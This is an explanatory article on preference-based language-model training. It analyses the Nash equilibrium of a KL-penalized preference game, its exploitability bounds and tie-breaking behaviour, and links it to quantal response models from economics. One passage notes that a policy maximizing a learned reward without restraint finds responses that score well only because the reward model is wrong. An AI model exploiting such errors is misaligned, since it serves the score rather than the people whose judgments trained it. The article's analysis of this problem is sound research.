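# Whose preferences does a regularized equilibrium policy represent?

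## What was the game meant to represent, and what does the regularizer add?

A regularized equilibrium policy results from one way of training a language model on human judgments. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to define a game in which a player wins by giving the response people prefer. They then look for the game's equilibrium, adding a penalty that keeps the trained model close to an earlier version of itself. The penalty changes the game, so training generally aims at a different solution from that of the game built from the preferences alone. It is not obvious whose preferences, if anyone's, the new solution represents.

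### Policies, preferences and rewards

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a given prompt. Every language model is a policy. It can give different answers to the same question, and training changes how likely each answer is. The penalty is defined relative to a fixed reference policy, written μ. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference policy is most often the model as it was just after learning to follow instructions, though it can also be a later checkpoint.

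Human preferences enter the game through a preference model, a function P(y ≻ y′) that gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ on a given prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) build their whole method on this model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Because P is an average, it records how people split on each pair, but not how strongly anyone feels or who took which side. It also depends on who the people are. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey applying voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that a small pool of annotators has to stand in for a much larger population of users, and that many prominent systems replace the split on each pair with a majority vote before training begins. Munos and colleagues suggest first basing the preference model on another language model's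 judgments, then correcting it with human data. From here on, "people's preferences" means the preferences of whatever population P represents.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first reduces the comparisons to a reward, a single number r(y) for each response. It uses the Bradley-Terry assumption that the log-odds of preferring y to y′ equal r(y) − r(y′). A response whose reward is higher by log 9, about 2.2, should therefore win nine comparisons in ten.

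A single reward scale cannot represent every pattern of preference, but the fitting procedure returns one regardless. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward function, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that people prefer a response to an alternative drawn at random from the comparison pool. So the fitted reward can change when the pool changes, even if nobody's preferences do. Munos and colleagues prove that it does depend on the pool whenever the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry form.

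RLHF then looks for the policy π that maximizes, averaged over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from the trained policy π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The regularizer subtracts τ units of reward for each nat of divergence, so a value of τ, the regularization strength, is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

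The distance is small when the trained policy drops some of the reference model's common responses, but large when it favors a response the reference model almost never gives. Suppose μ spreads its probability evenly over three responses and the trained policy always gives the same one of them. The distance is log 3, about 1.1 nats. If the trained policy instead always gives a response that μ gives once in a million tries, the distance is 13.8 nats. If μ gives a response zero probability, the penalty rules it out completely, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes.

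### The preference game

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the method that Munos and colleagues proposed, skips the reward. Two players each pick a policy, each policy answers the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response. Training seeks

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival. When both players use it they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching policy alone. The two payoffs always add up to one and the rules treat both players alike, so at equilibrium each wins half the time. It follows that people do not, on average, prefer any other policy to π\*. That property is what the game was built to deliver.

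A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response. When one exists, the equilibrium policy always gives it, so the difficulty arises only when there is none.

Munos and colleagues give a small example with three responses and three types of people, taken here in equal numbers. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂, and each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. If indifference counts as half a vote, y₂ beats y₁ with a share of 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) = 2/3. By the same calculation, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂. This is a majority cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A policy that always gives the same response loses two-thirds of comparisons to the response that beats it. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any fixed response, because its three responses have win rates of 1/2,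 2/3 and 1/3. No rival can beat this uniform mix more than half the time, and it is the only equilibrium.

In the example, Type 1 is indifferent between y₂ and y₃, and between y₃ and y₁, but not between y₂ and y₁. No consistent scoring of the three responses produces these preferences, but combining the preferences of consistent people can also create a cycle. In an appendix, Munos and colleagues describe three people who each rank the responses strictly and consistently. Their combined preferences still form a cycle, with a 2/3 majority in each comparison.

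Voting theorists had long known this solution as a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Kreweras and then to Fishburn, who developed it systematically. Machine learning researchers later rediscovered it as the von Neumann winner. Halpern and colleagues describe the lottery as spreading its probability over the responses in the cycle, so the target still reflects the disagreement.

RLHF treats the same population differently. If the comparison pool contains the three responses equally often, all three have the same Borda score and the fitted rewards tie. Only the penalty then affects which policy is best, so the best policy is μ, whatever μ is. Without a penalty, reward maximization gives only y₁ if type 1 is slightly rarer than the others, and only y₂ if it is slightly more common. The equilibrium of the preference game changes smoothly over the same range, which Munos and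 colleagues consider an advantage.

### What the penalty adds

In practice NLHF has a penalty too. Munos and colleagues replace the plain win rate with

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\mu),$$

so that each player earns its win rate minus τ times its own distance from μ. The Nash equilibrium of this new game is the anchored equilibrium. It comes with a weaker promise than the maximal lottery does: no rival beats it once both sides have paid for their distance from the reference model. A rival that people plainly prefer may exist and be too far away to count. Win rates never exceed one, so at τ = 0.1 a policy that settles on the once-in-a-million response pays 1.38 in penalty, more than any number of won comparisons could repay.

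The usual reason for accepting the penalty is that what training learns from people contains errors. A reward model is reliable only near the responses it has seen, and a policy that maximizes it without restraint can find responses that score well because the model is wrong about them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason RLHF typically includes the penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical lessons from such training, calls the symptom "reference drift". Reward and distance from the reference climb together while quality on held-out tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Munos and colleagues have a similar motive. They expect the preference model to be more accurate on responses like those μ gives, and they add that a developer may need to stay near a policy known to be safe.

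The regularizer also helps keep the text readable. According to Lambert, over-optimized models produce repeated passages, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. People comparing two fluent responses had no chance to say that they dislike such output.

The remaining reasons are mathematical and have nothing to do with what people want. A preference game can have several equilibria when comparisons tie, but the penalized game always has exactly one, and training finds it more easily. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps of their algorithm, the distance to the anchored equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is halved, the algorithm needs about four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

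The penalty can also make maximizing reward and winning comparisons require different policies, even when the reward describes people's preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose true rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2, and assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Without the penalty, y₂ is best for both goals. But suppose a strong penalty forces the policy to give y₁ twice as often as y₂. The highest average reward it can then earn is about 0.73, from a mix of y₁ and y₂. Always giving y₃ earns only 0.69, yet people prefer y₃ to that mix by 50 to 49.

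Lambert reports that, as of 2026, a KL penalty toward a reference model is the most popular regularizer and appears in most RLHF implementations. It is less common outside RLHF. Much current training rewards a model for answers that a program can check, in mathematics or coding, and such rewards are harder to exploit. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course lecture, Lambert says that reasoning models often dropped the penalty and that recipes for tool-using agents are now dropping it too. Its examples are GLM-5, which removed the penalty, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, which have no reference policy.

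Practice varies even there. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, kept a small penalty of 0.001 while training a model to search the web, because the policy became more random without it (entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12, compared with 0.94 with the penalty). The reference was the model at the start of that stage, already several stages of training away from the original. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a penalty toward a fixed base model can stall training for exponentially many steps, and they recommend repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy. A reference that keeps moving limits the size of each step more than it ties the final policy to any particular model.

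The shift away from penalties matters less than it might seem for the question of whose preferences a policy represents. When a program checks the answers, training does not aggregate any population's preferences. Lambert also notes, in the book's chapter on reasoning models, that these models still go through large amounts of RLHF.

### What "represent" can mean

A policy can represent people in at least four ways, and it can succeed in one while failing in another.

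The policy may be optimal under their preferences, meaning that on average they do not prefer any other policy to it. The maximal lottery has this property by construction.

A policy could also represent people by matching its probabilities to their choices, so that a response chosen by a fifth of the population comes up a fifth of the time. An optimal policy need not do this. Offered y₁ and y₂, a third of the three-type population chooses y₁ and two thirds choose y₂, but the uniform equilibrium gives those responses equally often. Whether the probabilities match also depends on the choice people face. In the appendix example, each response is the favorite of one of the three consistent people, so the uniform mix matches their first choices but not their choices between pairs.

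A policy may instead represent people because a fair procedure produced it or because it serves their welfare. Fairness is usually defined by a list of conditions. One is that adding an exact copy of a response should make no difference, which maximal lotteries satisfy according to Halpern and colleagues. Judging welfare requires knowing how much people care and deciding how to combine their utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities ranks the first response higher. Single comparisons cannot settle such cases, because P is the same for a population evenly split by strong preferences as for one that is indifferent.

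The last sense is responsiveness, which means that the policy changes when people's preferences change, and not otherwise. We can test this by varying people's preferences while holding everything else fixed, then varying other things while holding preferences fixed. RLHF on the tied population fails the second test, because swapping μ changes the policy completely even though nobody's preferences change.

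The unpenalized equilibrium passes because it changes with the population, but it doesn't move in the direction the growing group would want. Under the formula of Munos and colleagues, the probability of y₃ equals type 1's share of the population, even though type 1 has no strict preference involving y₃ and only prefers y₂ to y₁. As type 1's share grows, y₂ beats y₁ by more. This makes y₃ more useful to a player because y₃ beats y₂, so y₃ gains probability, while y₁ and y₂ lose it equally.

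All of this holds without a penalty. Adding one allows three readings of the anchored equilibrium. It may express people's intended preferences, with the penalty correcting for errors and omissions in the comparisons. It may be a compromise between the reference model and the people whose comparisons P is based on, with τ setting the balance. Or it may be an artifact of the method, shaped by the μ, τ and penalty that developers chose to keep training stable.

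## How far does the regularizer move the equilibrium?

The size of the shift depends on τ, μ and how large the majorities are. A formula for the anchored equilibrium gives the shift exactly in small games and bounds it in large ones.

### A formula for the anchored equilibrium

Suppose the opponent's policy π′ is fixed. A player then looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y\succ\pi')\;-\;\tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

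where P(y ≻ π′) is the win rate of response y against π′. The opponent's own penalty drops out because the player cannot change it. At the maximum, no small transfer of probability from one response to another can raise the payoff. This requires P(y ≻ π′) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) to be the same for every response, so π(y) must be proportional to μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ). At equilibrium both players use the same policy, written π_τ from here on, which gives

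$$\pi_\tau(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_\tau)}{\tau}\right).$$

The policy appears on both sides of the formula because a response's win rate depends on the responses it is compared with. RLHF has a similar formula with the reward r(y) in place of the win rate. The reward doesn't depend on the policy, so in RLHF the formula gives the policy directly.

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) write the same equation in terms of unnormalized log-probabilities and note that every NLHF algorithm is meant to find its solution. They call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term economists introduced for equilibria among players who make errors.

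Munos and colleagues prove that a solution exists. Each player's payoff is concave in that player's own policy and convex in the opponent's, and a standard minimax theorem then guarantees an equilibrium. Their uniqueness proof uses a general result about concave games, but a shorter argument works here. Suppose two policies π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the formula. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, and average the result under π₁ and then under π₂. The difference between the two averages is

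$$\tau\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1)] = P(\pi_1\succ\pi_1)-P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-P(\pi_2\succ\pi_1)+P(\pi_2\succ\pi_2).$$

The right-hand side is zero because a policy wins half the time against itself and the two middle win rates add up to one. Both distances must then be zero, so the policies are identical. At τ = 0 the equation holds trivially, so it no longer rules out a second equilibrium. Horwitz and colleagues also show that the two players cannot be in equilibrium with different policies.

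The factor μ(y) keeps π_τ(y) at zero wherever μ(y) is zero. Horwitz and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that μ gives every response some probability, so π_τ also gives some probability to every response, including those that everyone dislikes. Because win rates lie between zero and one, preferences can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), or about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. A response with a one-in-a-million probability under μ can therefore reach at most about 2% under π_τ.

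### Two responses

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives A.

With the penalty, we need the difference between the win rates of A and B. Against an opponent who gives A, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 30%. Against an opponent who gives B, the figures are 70% and 50%. The gap is 0.2 either way, so it is 0.2 against any mixture, and the formula becomes

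$$\frac{\pi_\tau(A)}{\pi_\tau(B)}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{0.2/\tau}.$$

At τ = 0.1 the exponential is about 7.4, which is too small to overcome the nine-to-one odds against A. The policy gives A with probability 0.45, so it gives B more often even though most people prefer A. At τ = 0.05 the exponential is about 55 and the probability of A rises to 0.86. The two responses are equally likely at τ = 0.2/log 9, or about 0.091, and A is more likely only below that value.

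For a majority of size q that prefers A, the crossover is at τ = (q − 1/2)/log 9. With a 51% majority, the policy favors A only if τ is below about 0.0046. Even if everyone prefers A, τ must be below 0.23, and at τ = 0.3 the policy gives B 63% of the time although nobody prefers it. The crossover depends only logarithmically on how rare A is under μ. If μ gave A once in a thousand tries instead of once in ten, the crossover for the 70% majority would fall from 0.091 to 0.029.

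These values of τ don't carry over to RLHF. For the same population, the Bradley-Terry reward of A exceeds that of B by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is more than four times the gap in win rates. With τ = 0.1, the RLHF policy would output A 99.8% of the time.

The form of the penalty matters too. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, study the same game with other regularizers, including the forward KL divergence, KL(μ‖π), which swaps the places of the two policies. Repeating the calculation with this penalty gives

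$$\pi(y)=\frac{\tau\,\mu(y)}{\lambda-P(y\succ\pi)},$$

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with τ = 0.1, the policy now gives A 59% of the time instead of 45%. The population, the reference model and the coefficient are all unchanged, but the policy's usual answer is different. A given τ need not mean the same strength in the two penalties, so the example does not show that forward KL is weaker in general. It does show that the majority's view and the reference model alone do not determine the outcome.

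The choice also affects language models. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B and LLaMA-8B, more forward KL made responses shorter, while the usual KL penalty improved the raw win rate. On Mistral-7B, a combination of the two worked best.

### A majority cycle

The two-response game has a clear winner. In a cycle like the earlier one, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with two-thirds of the vote, and the unpenalized equilibrium gives each response one-third of the time. Suppose the reference model gives X 80% of the time and Y and Z 10% each.

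The policy gives responses X, Y and Z with probabilities x, y and z. Against this policy, X wins with probability 1/2 + (y − z)/6, because it tends to beat Y and lose to Z. The rates for Y and Z are 1/2 + (z − x)/6 and 1/2 + (x − y)/6. Putting these rates into the formula and solving numerically gives the following equilibria. The last column is the win rate of a rival that always gives Z, which is the best rival in every row.

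| τ | X | Y | Z | Win rate of always giving Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 61.7% |
| 0.2 | 75.1% | 6.5% | 18.4% | 61.4% |
| 0.1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 59.4% |
| 0.05 | 44.9% | 13.2% | 41.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.02 | 35.3% | 24.5% | 40.2% | 51.8% |
| 0.01 | 33.8% | 29.0% | 37.2% | 50.8% |
| no penalty | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |

At τ = 0.1 the policy is still far from the uniform mix, and people prefer Z to the policy's answers 59% of the time. The reference model and the unpenalized equilibrium both give Y and Z equally often, but the anchored equilibrium gives Z more than four times as often as Y. This is because Z does well against an opponent that often gives X, while Y does badly.

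The probability of Y falls below 10% before it rises toward a third. The anchored equilibrium therefore isn't an average of the reference model and the maximal lottery, since any average of the two would give Y between 10% and a third.

At τ = 0.02, Z is the most common response, although neither μ nor the maximal lottery favors it. The reference model favors X, but it mainly raises the share of Z, which beats X. The penalty is lower for X, so players would switch to X unless it also lost slightly more often than the alternatives. X loses more often only if Z is more common than Y. When τ is small, Z's share is about 2τ log 8 above one third, Y's is below it by the same amount, and X's is almost exactly one third.

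The three-type population described earlier behaved similarly without any penalty. Growth in one group raised the probability of a response about which that group had no strict preference. In both cases, the mixture has to keep the opponent from gaining by switching, which can require putting more probability on a response that neither people nor the reference model particularly favor.

### How much can a rival gain?

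The exploitability of a policy is how far above one half the best rival's win rate against it can rise. For the anchored equilibrium it follows from the same formula. Taking logarithms gives

$$P(y\succ\pi_\tau)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\mu(y)}+c,$$

where c is the same for every response. Average this over the responses of a rival π, then over those of π_τ itself, whose win rate against itself is one half. Subtracting the second result from the first removes c and leaves

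$$P(\pi\succ\pi_\tau)-\tfrac12=\tau\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\tau)\big].$$

The last term in the brackets cannot help the rival, because a KL divergence is never negative. Dropping it gives the bound

$$P(\pi\succ\pi_\tau)\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tau\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)\big].$$

A rival policy's win rate against the equilibrium policy can exceed one half by at most τ times how much farther the rival is from the reference model. In the cycle at τ = 0.1, the policy that always gives Z is 2.30 nats from the reference model, and the equilibrium policy is 0.15 nats from it. This limits the win rate of always giving Z to 71%, and its actual win rate is 59%.

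On average, people prefer the anchored equilibrium π_τ at least half the time over any policy that is as close to the reference model or closer. It therefore has the defining property of a maximal lottery, but only when more distant policies are excluded.

The equilibrium policy π_τ always beats the reference model μ unless the two are identical. Setting π = μ in the exact equation shows that π_τ's win rate against μ exceeds 50% by τ times the sum of the two KL divergences between them. In the cycle at τ = 0.1, this win rate is 52.7%. Because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, the sum of the divergences cannot exceed 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, that limit is 5 nats, however strong people's preferences are and however long the responses are.

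Five nats is very little for a long text. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) prove that the KL divergence over a whole conversation is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, and note that a step can be a single token. Over a 500-token response, 5 nats allows an average of 0.01 nats per token.

Rivals can be much farther from the reference model. Suppose a rival policy always outputs the same 500-token text, and the reference model gives each token a probability of 60% given the tokens before it. The rival's distance from the reference model is then 500 × log(1/0.6), or about 255 nats. At τ = 0.1, the bound allows its win rate to exceed one half by about 25, but the largest possible excess is 0.5. The bound guarantees nothing once a rival's extra distance passes 1/(2τ).

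When the guarantee is empty, the rival can win but does not have to. Suppose everyone prefers that text to every other response and is indifferent among the rest. Its win rate then exceeds that of any other response by 0.5, and the formula multiplies its odds by exp(5), or about 148. With starting odds of exp(−255), the trained policy would still almost never give the text, and the rival that always gives it would win almost every comparison. The text would become common only if τ were below about 0.002.

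This example exaggerates the problem, because people rarely care about one exact wording. Suppose they care only whether an answer includes a worked example. All the texts that include one then have the same win rate, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their proportions as they were under μ. The group behaves like a single response whose probability under μ is the sum of its members' probabilities. A in the two-response game could be such a group, and the results of 0.45 and 0.86 would then hold at any length, even if each text in the group had a minute probability. Length does the most harm when people want something that the reference model rarely produces in any wording.

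### Bounds from other regularized games

Most published bounds concern games in which players receive a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy, because the divergence from a uniform policy over n responses is log n minus the entropy. The exploitability bound is then at most τ log n.

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, choose τ according to the error ε they are willing to accept. They show that with τ = (ε/4)/(log|A| + log|B|), where |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions open to the two players, they can find a policy pair from which the players could gain at most ε in total by deviating. In a symmetric preference game, each player could gain at most ε/2, or 4τ log n. This bound is looser partly because half of ε allows for the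 algorithm stopping before it has fully converged.

In *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) prove that the bonus changes a player's average payoff at equilibrium, called the value, by at most τ log n, where n is the number of actions. This bound is uninformative for a preference game, because symmetry fixes the value at one half for every τ. The two-response policy can go from always giving A to mostly giving B without changing the value. A second inequality in the same lemma is more informative. It compares what a policy earns against its worst opponent with and without the bonus, and for the regularized equilibrium the bound is again τ log n.

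For text, a uniform reference gives an even weaker guarantee than a language model does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logarithm of the number of 500-token texts is about 5,800, compared with the 255 nats in the example above. Games with many steps have the same difficulty. *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) restates the result of Cen and colleagues for such games. The largest permitted τ in that version contains the factor 1 − γ, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The closer γ is to one, the longer the game effectively lasts and the smaller τ has to be.

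These works treat the shift as an error. Zeng and colleagues write that they are interested in the regularized solution only if they can learn about the original problem from it. Like Cen and colleagues, they add entropy because it makes the equilibrium easier to find. With Cen and colleagues' method, halving τ halves the error bound and roughly doubles the number of steps.

Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2022) encountered this trade-off in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*. They studied a seven-player version of the board game Diplomacy in which each player chooses one of 21 trained bots. Their estimate of the equilibrium moved erratically with no entropy bonus and hardly moved from its uniform starting mix with a large fixed bonus. They got better results by reducing the bonus in stages.

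For a researcher who wants the original equilibrium, the best τ is the smallest one that the computing budget allows. This rule doesn't carry over to NLHF, because its penalty also guards against errors in the preference model. Tang and colleagues found that adding a penalty to an unpenalized method raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark from 28.5% to 35.4%. Gemma-2B's rose only from 50.5% to 51.8%. A policy can thus move away from the equilibrium of a learned preference game and still do better on a separate test. A developer can't use the bounds to predict when this will happen, because the bounds are on win rates under the preference model used in training.

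### Which equilibrium survives as τ goes to zero?

Suppose two responses, A₁ and A₂, tie with each other and both beat everything else. Any mixture of the two is then an equilibrium of the unpenalized game. The anchored equilibrium is unique for every positive τ, so it approaches one particular mixture as the penalty shrinks to zero.

To find it, let ν be any equilibrium of the unpenalized game. No policy beats ν, so ν wins at least half the time against π_τ. Putting ν in the rival's place in the exact equation gives

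$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau\|\mu)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_\tau)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu).$$

The anchored equilibrium is therefore at least as close to μ as every unpenalized equilibrium. If the number of responses is finite and μ gives all of them some probability, exploitability goes to zero as τ does, so any limit of the anchored equilibria is an unpenalized equilibrium. That limit must be the one with the smallest KL divergence from μ, which is unique because mixtures of equilibria are also equilibria and the divergence is strictly convex. If μ gives some responses zero probability, the same argument applies to the game without them.

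For larger values of τ, the inequality also implies that the divergence from ν to π_τ is smaller than the divergence from ν to μ, by at least the distance π_τ has moved from μ. Training to the anchored equilibrium therefore always brings the policy closer to every maximal lottery as measured by this divergence, even if single probabilities, like that of Y in the cycle, move further away.

In the example with the tie, the limiting policy keeps A₁ and A₂ in the proportions they had under μ. If the reference model gave them 9% and 1% of the time, the limiting policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. Making the penalty smaller does not change this ratio. Near-ties behave almost the same way at ordinary values of τ. If 51% of people prefer A₂ to A₁, then at τ = 0.05 A₂ still makes up only about 12% of the times the policy gives either one.

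With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium that remains as τ goes to zero is the most random one. Gemp and colleagues rely on a related result by McKelvey and Palfrey, who showed that in almost all games a path of regularized equilibria leads from the uniform mix to one particular equilibrium. In games with more players, the path can double back, and following it then requires raising the bonus for a while before lowering it again. This doesn't happen in a preference game because there is only one regularized equilibrium for each positive τ.

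Regularizers also select equilibria in other kinds of games. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) uses one to pick a single equilibrium in games where players pursue a shared goal, and shows that this equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. The choice can matter a great deal in such games, because everyone may be better off in one equilibrium than in another. In a preference game, however, all unpenalized equilibria tie, so the choice among them has no effect on the average win rate.

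People can care strongly about the choice between two responses even when their preferences average out to a tie. Suppose half the population strongly prefers A₁, the other half strongly prefers A₂, and there are no other responses. Because the comparison is an exact tie, the exponential has no effect on the odds. If the reference model gives A₁ 90% of the time, the equilibrium policy does too, whether τ is large or close to zero.

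## Is the randomness in a quantal response equilibrium error or preference?

Economists have used the formula for the anchored equilibrium, without the factor μ, since the 1990s to describe how people play games. Horwitz and colleagues call it a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a name that suggests a favorable reading of the penalty. People do not always choose the best action, so a policy that sometimes gives a less preferred response might simply be realistic. Whether that reading is right depends on where the randomness in a QRE comes from.

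### Players who usually choose well

In a game, the payoff of each action depends on what the other players do. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) adds a random shock to each payoff, and each player takes the action with the highest total of payoff and shock. Players usually choose the best action, but the shocks sometimes lead them to choose a worse one. This happens less often the lower the worse action's payoff is relative to the best. Players also expect each other to choose in this noisy way. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities that results when everyone responds to those same probabilities, shocks included.

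Most applications assume that the shocks are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, multiplied by a scale τ. If action j has expected payoff u_j, a player then chooses it with probability

$$p_j=\frac{\exp(u_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k/\tau)}.$$

This is the logit formula. Economists usually write λ for 1/τ and call it the precision. At λ = 0 a player picks every action equally often, and as λ grows the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. Bland and Turocy (2024) recall in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that one of the original aims of quantal response equilibrium was to let researchers estimate behavior from data when people depart from Nash play.

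Quantal response equilibrium can help explain an experiment by the economist Jack Ochs in which two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins four units if both choose heads and one unit if both choose tails, and player 2 wins one unit if the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads half the time, because any other mix would give player 2 a reason to favor one side. Player 2 chooses heads a fifth of the time. Changing player 1's prize for heads would change only player 2's mix. Most people find this odd, and Ochs's subjects didn't play that way.

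McKelvey and Palfrey fitted a logit QRE to Ochs's data, and Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated the exercise.

| Periods | Observed share of heads (player 1, player 2) | Fitted QRE | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7%, 36.6% | 61.6%, 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3%, 39.3% | 61.0%, 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0%, 30.2% | 61.4%, 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5%, 28.5% | 50.0%, 20.0% | effectively infinite |

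In periods 33–48, a single value of λ, 3.31, reproduces both players' frequencies almost exactly. Player 2 chooses heads 30% of the time, so heads earns player 1 about 0.34 cents on average and tails about 0.19. Multiplying the gap by 3.31 gives roughly 0.47, and exp(0.47) gives odds of about 1.6 to 1 that player 1 chooses heads, or 61%. The model fits the other blocks less well. In the last four periods, its best fit is the Nash equilibrium, which is some way from what people did. Turocy recovered McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates of λ but not their measure of fit. For the first block, they reported a log-likelihood of −1,747, while Turocy obtained −2,796.

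### Four routes to the same formula

The mathematics does not specify what a shock represents. In the psychology experiments that inspired the model, subjects judged which of two lights was brighter, and they erred more often when the lights were nearly equal. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes the shocks in these experiments as errors of perception. In a game, a player might similarly miscalculate what an action is worth.

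The logit formula can be derived from waiting times. If ε has the standard extreme value distribution, exp(−ε) has the distribution of a waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of one per minute. Choosing the action with the highest u_j/τ + ε_j is the same as choosing the one with the smallest exp(−u_j/τ)·exp(−ε_j), which is a waiting time with rate exp(u_j/τ). If the waiting times are independent, the probability that action j's is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, exp(u_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(u_k/τ), which is the logit probability.

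The same calculation works if nobody makes mistakes. Goeree and colleagues note that shocks can also stand for differences in risk aversion, envy or altruism. Each person then chooses exactly what they want, and the choices look random only to an observer who doesn't know about those differences. Economists call this a random utility model. A later primer, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), describes unobserved variables as the more common explanation of the noise in economics. In political science, Signorino (2003), in *Structure and Uncertainty*, lists two usual sources of random utility, error in the analyst's explanatory variables and "bounded rationality" in the people studied.

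An uneven μ can also arise in this calculation. Suppose option j comes in n_j variants, each with the same payoff and its own independent shock. The rates of the variants add up, so the probability of choosing some variant of j is proportional to n_j·exp(u_j/τ), where n_j takes the place of μ(j).

A third derivation uses no shocks. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, suppose that a person must make an effort to bring about the outcome they want, and that the effort counts against the payoff. For one particular measure of effort, the choice probabilities that best balance payoff against effort follow the logit formula. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (2015) measures effort by the KL divergence from a fixed prior strategy, which we can think of as what the person does without trying.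 If each nat of divergence subtracts τ from the payoff, the person solves the same problem as a player in the penalized preference game, with the prior strategy as μ and the payoffs u_j in place of win rates. The person therefore chooses option j with probability proportional to μ_j·exp(u_j/τ), which is the ordinary logit when μ is uniform.

People may also choose imperfectly because finding out which option is better takes attention. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study someone who can learn about the payoffs before choosing but loses τ units of utility per nat of information. The probability that they choose j is proportional to p̄_j·exp(u_j/τ), where p̄_j is the probability of choosing j averaged over their prior beliefs about the payoffs. Prior beliefs therefore affect the choice through p̄, which has the same place in this formula as μ has in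 the regularized policy.

But the person chooses p̄ to suit their beliefs, and this matters a lot when the payoffs are already known. In the earlier two-response example, 70% of people prefer A, but the reference model favors B and the anchored policy gives A only 45% of the time at τ = 0.1. An inattentive person who already knew that A wins more comparisons would have nothing to learn, so they would choose A every time and p̄ would put all its weight on A. The control-cost model fits the anchored player better, because its default stays fixed even when it is a bad one.

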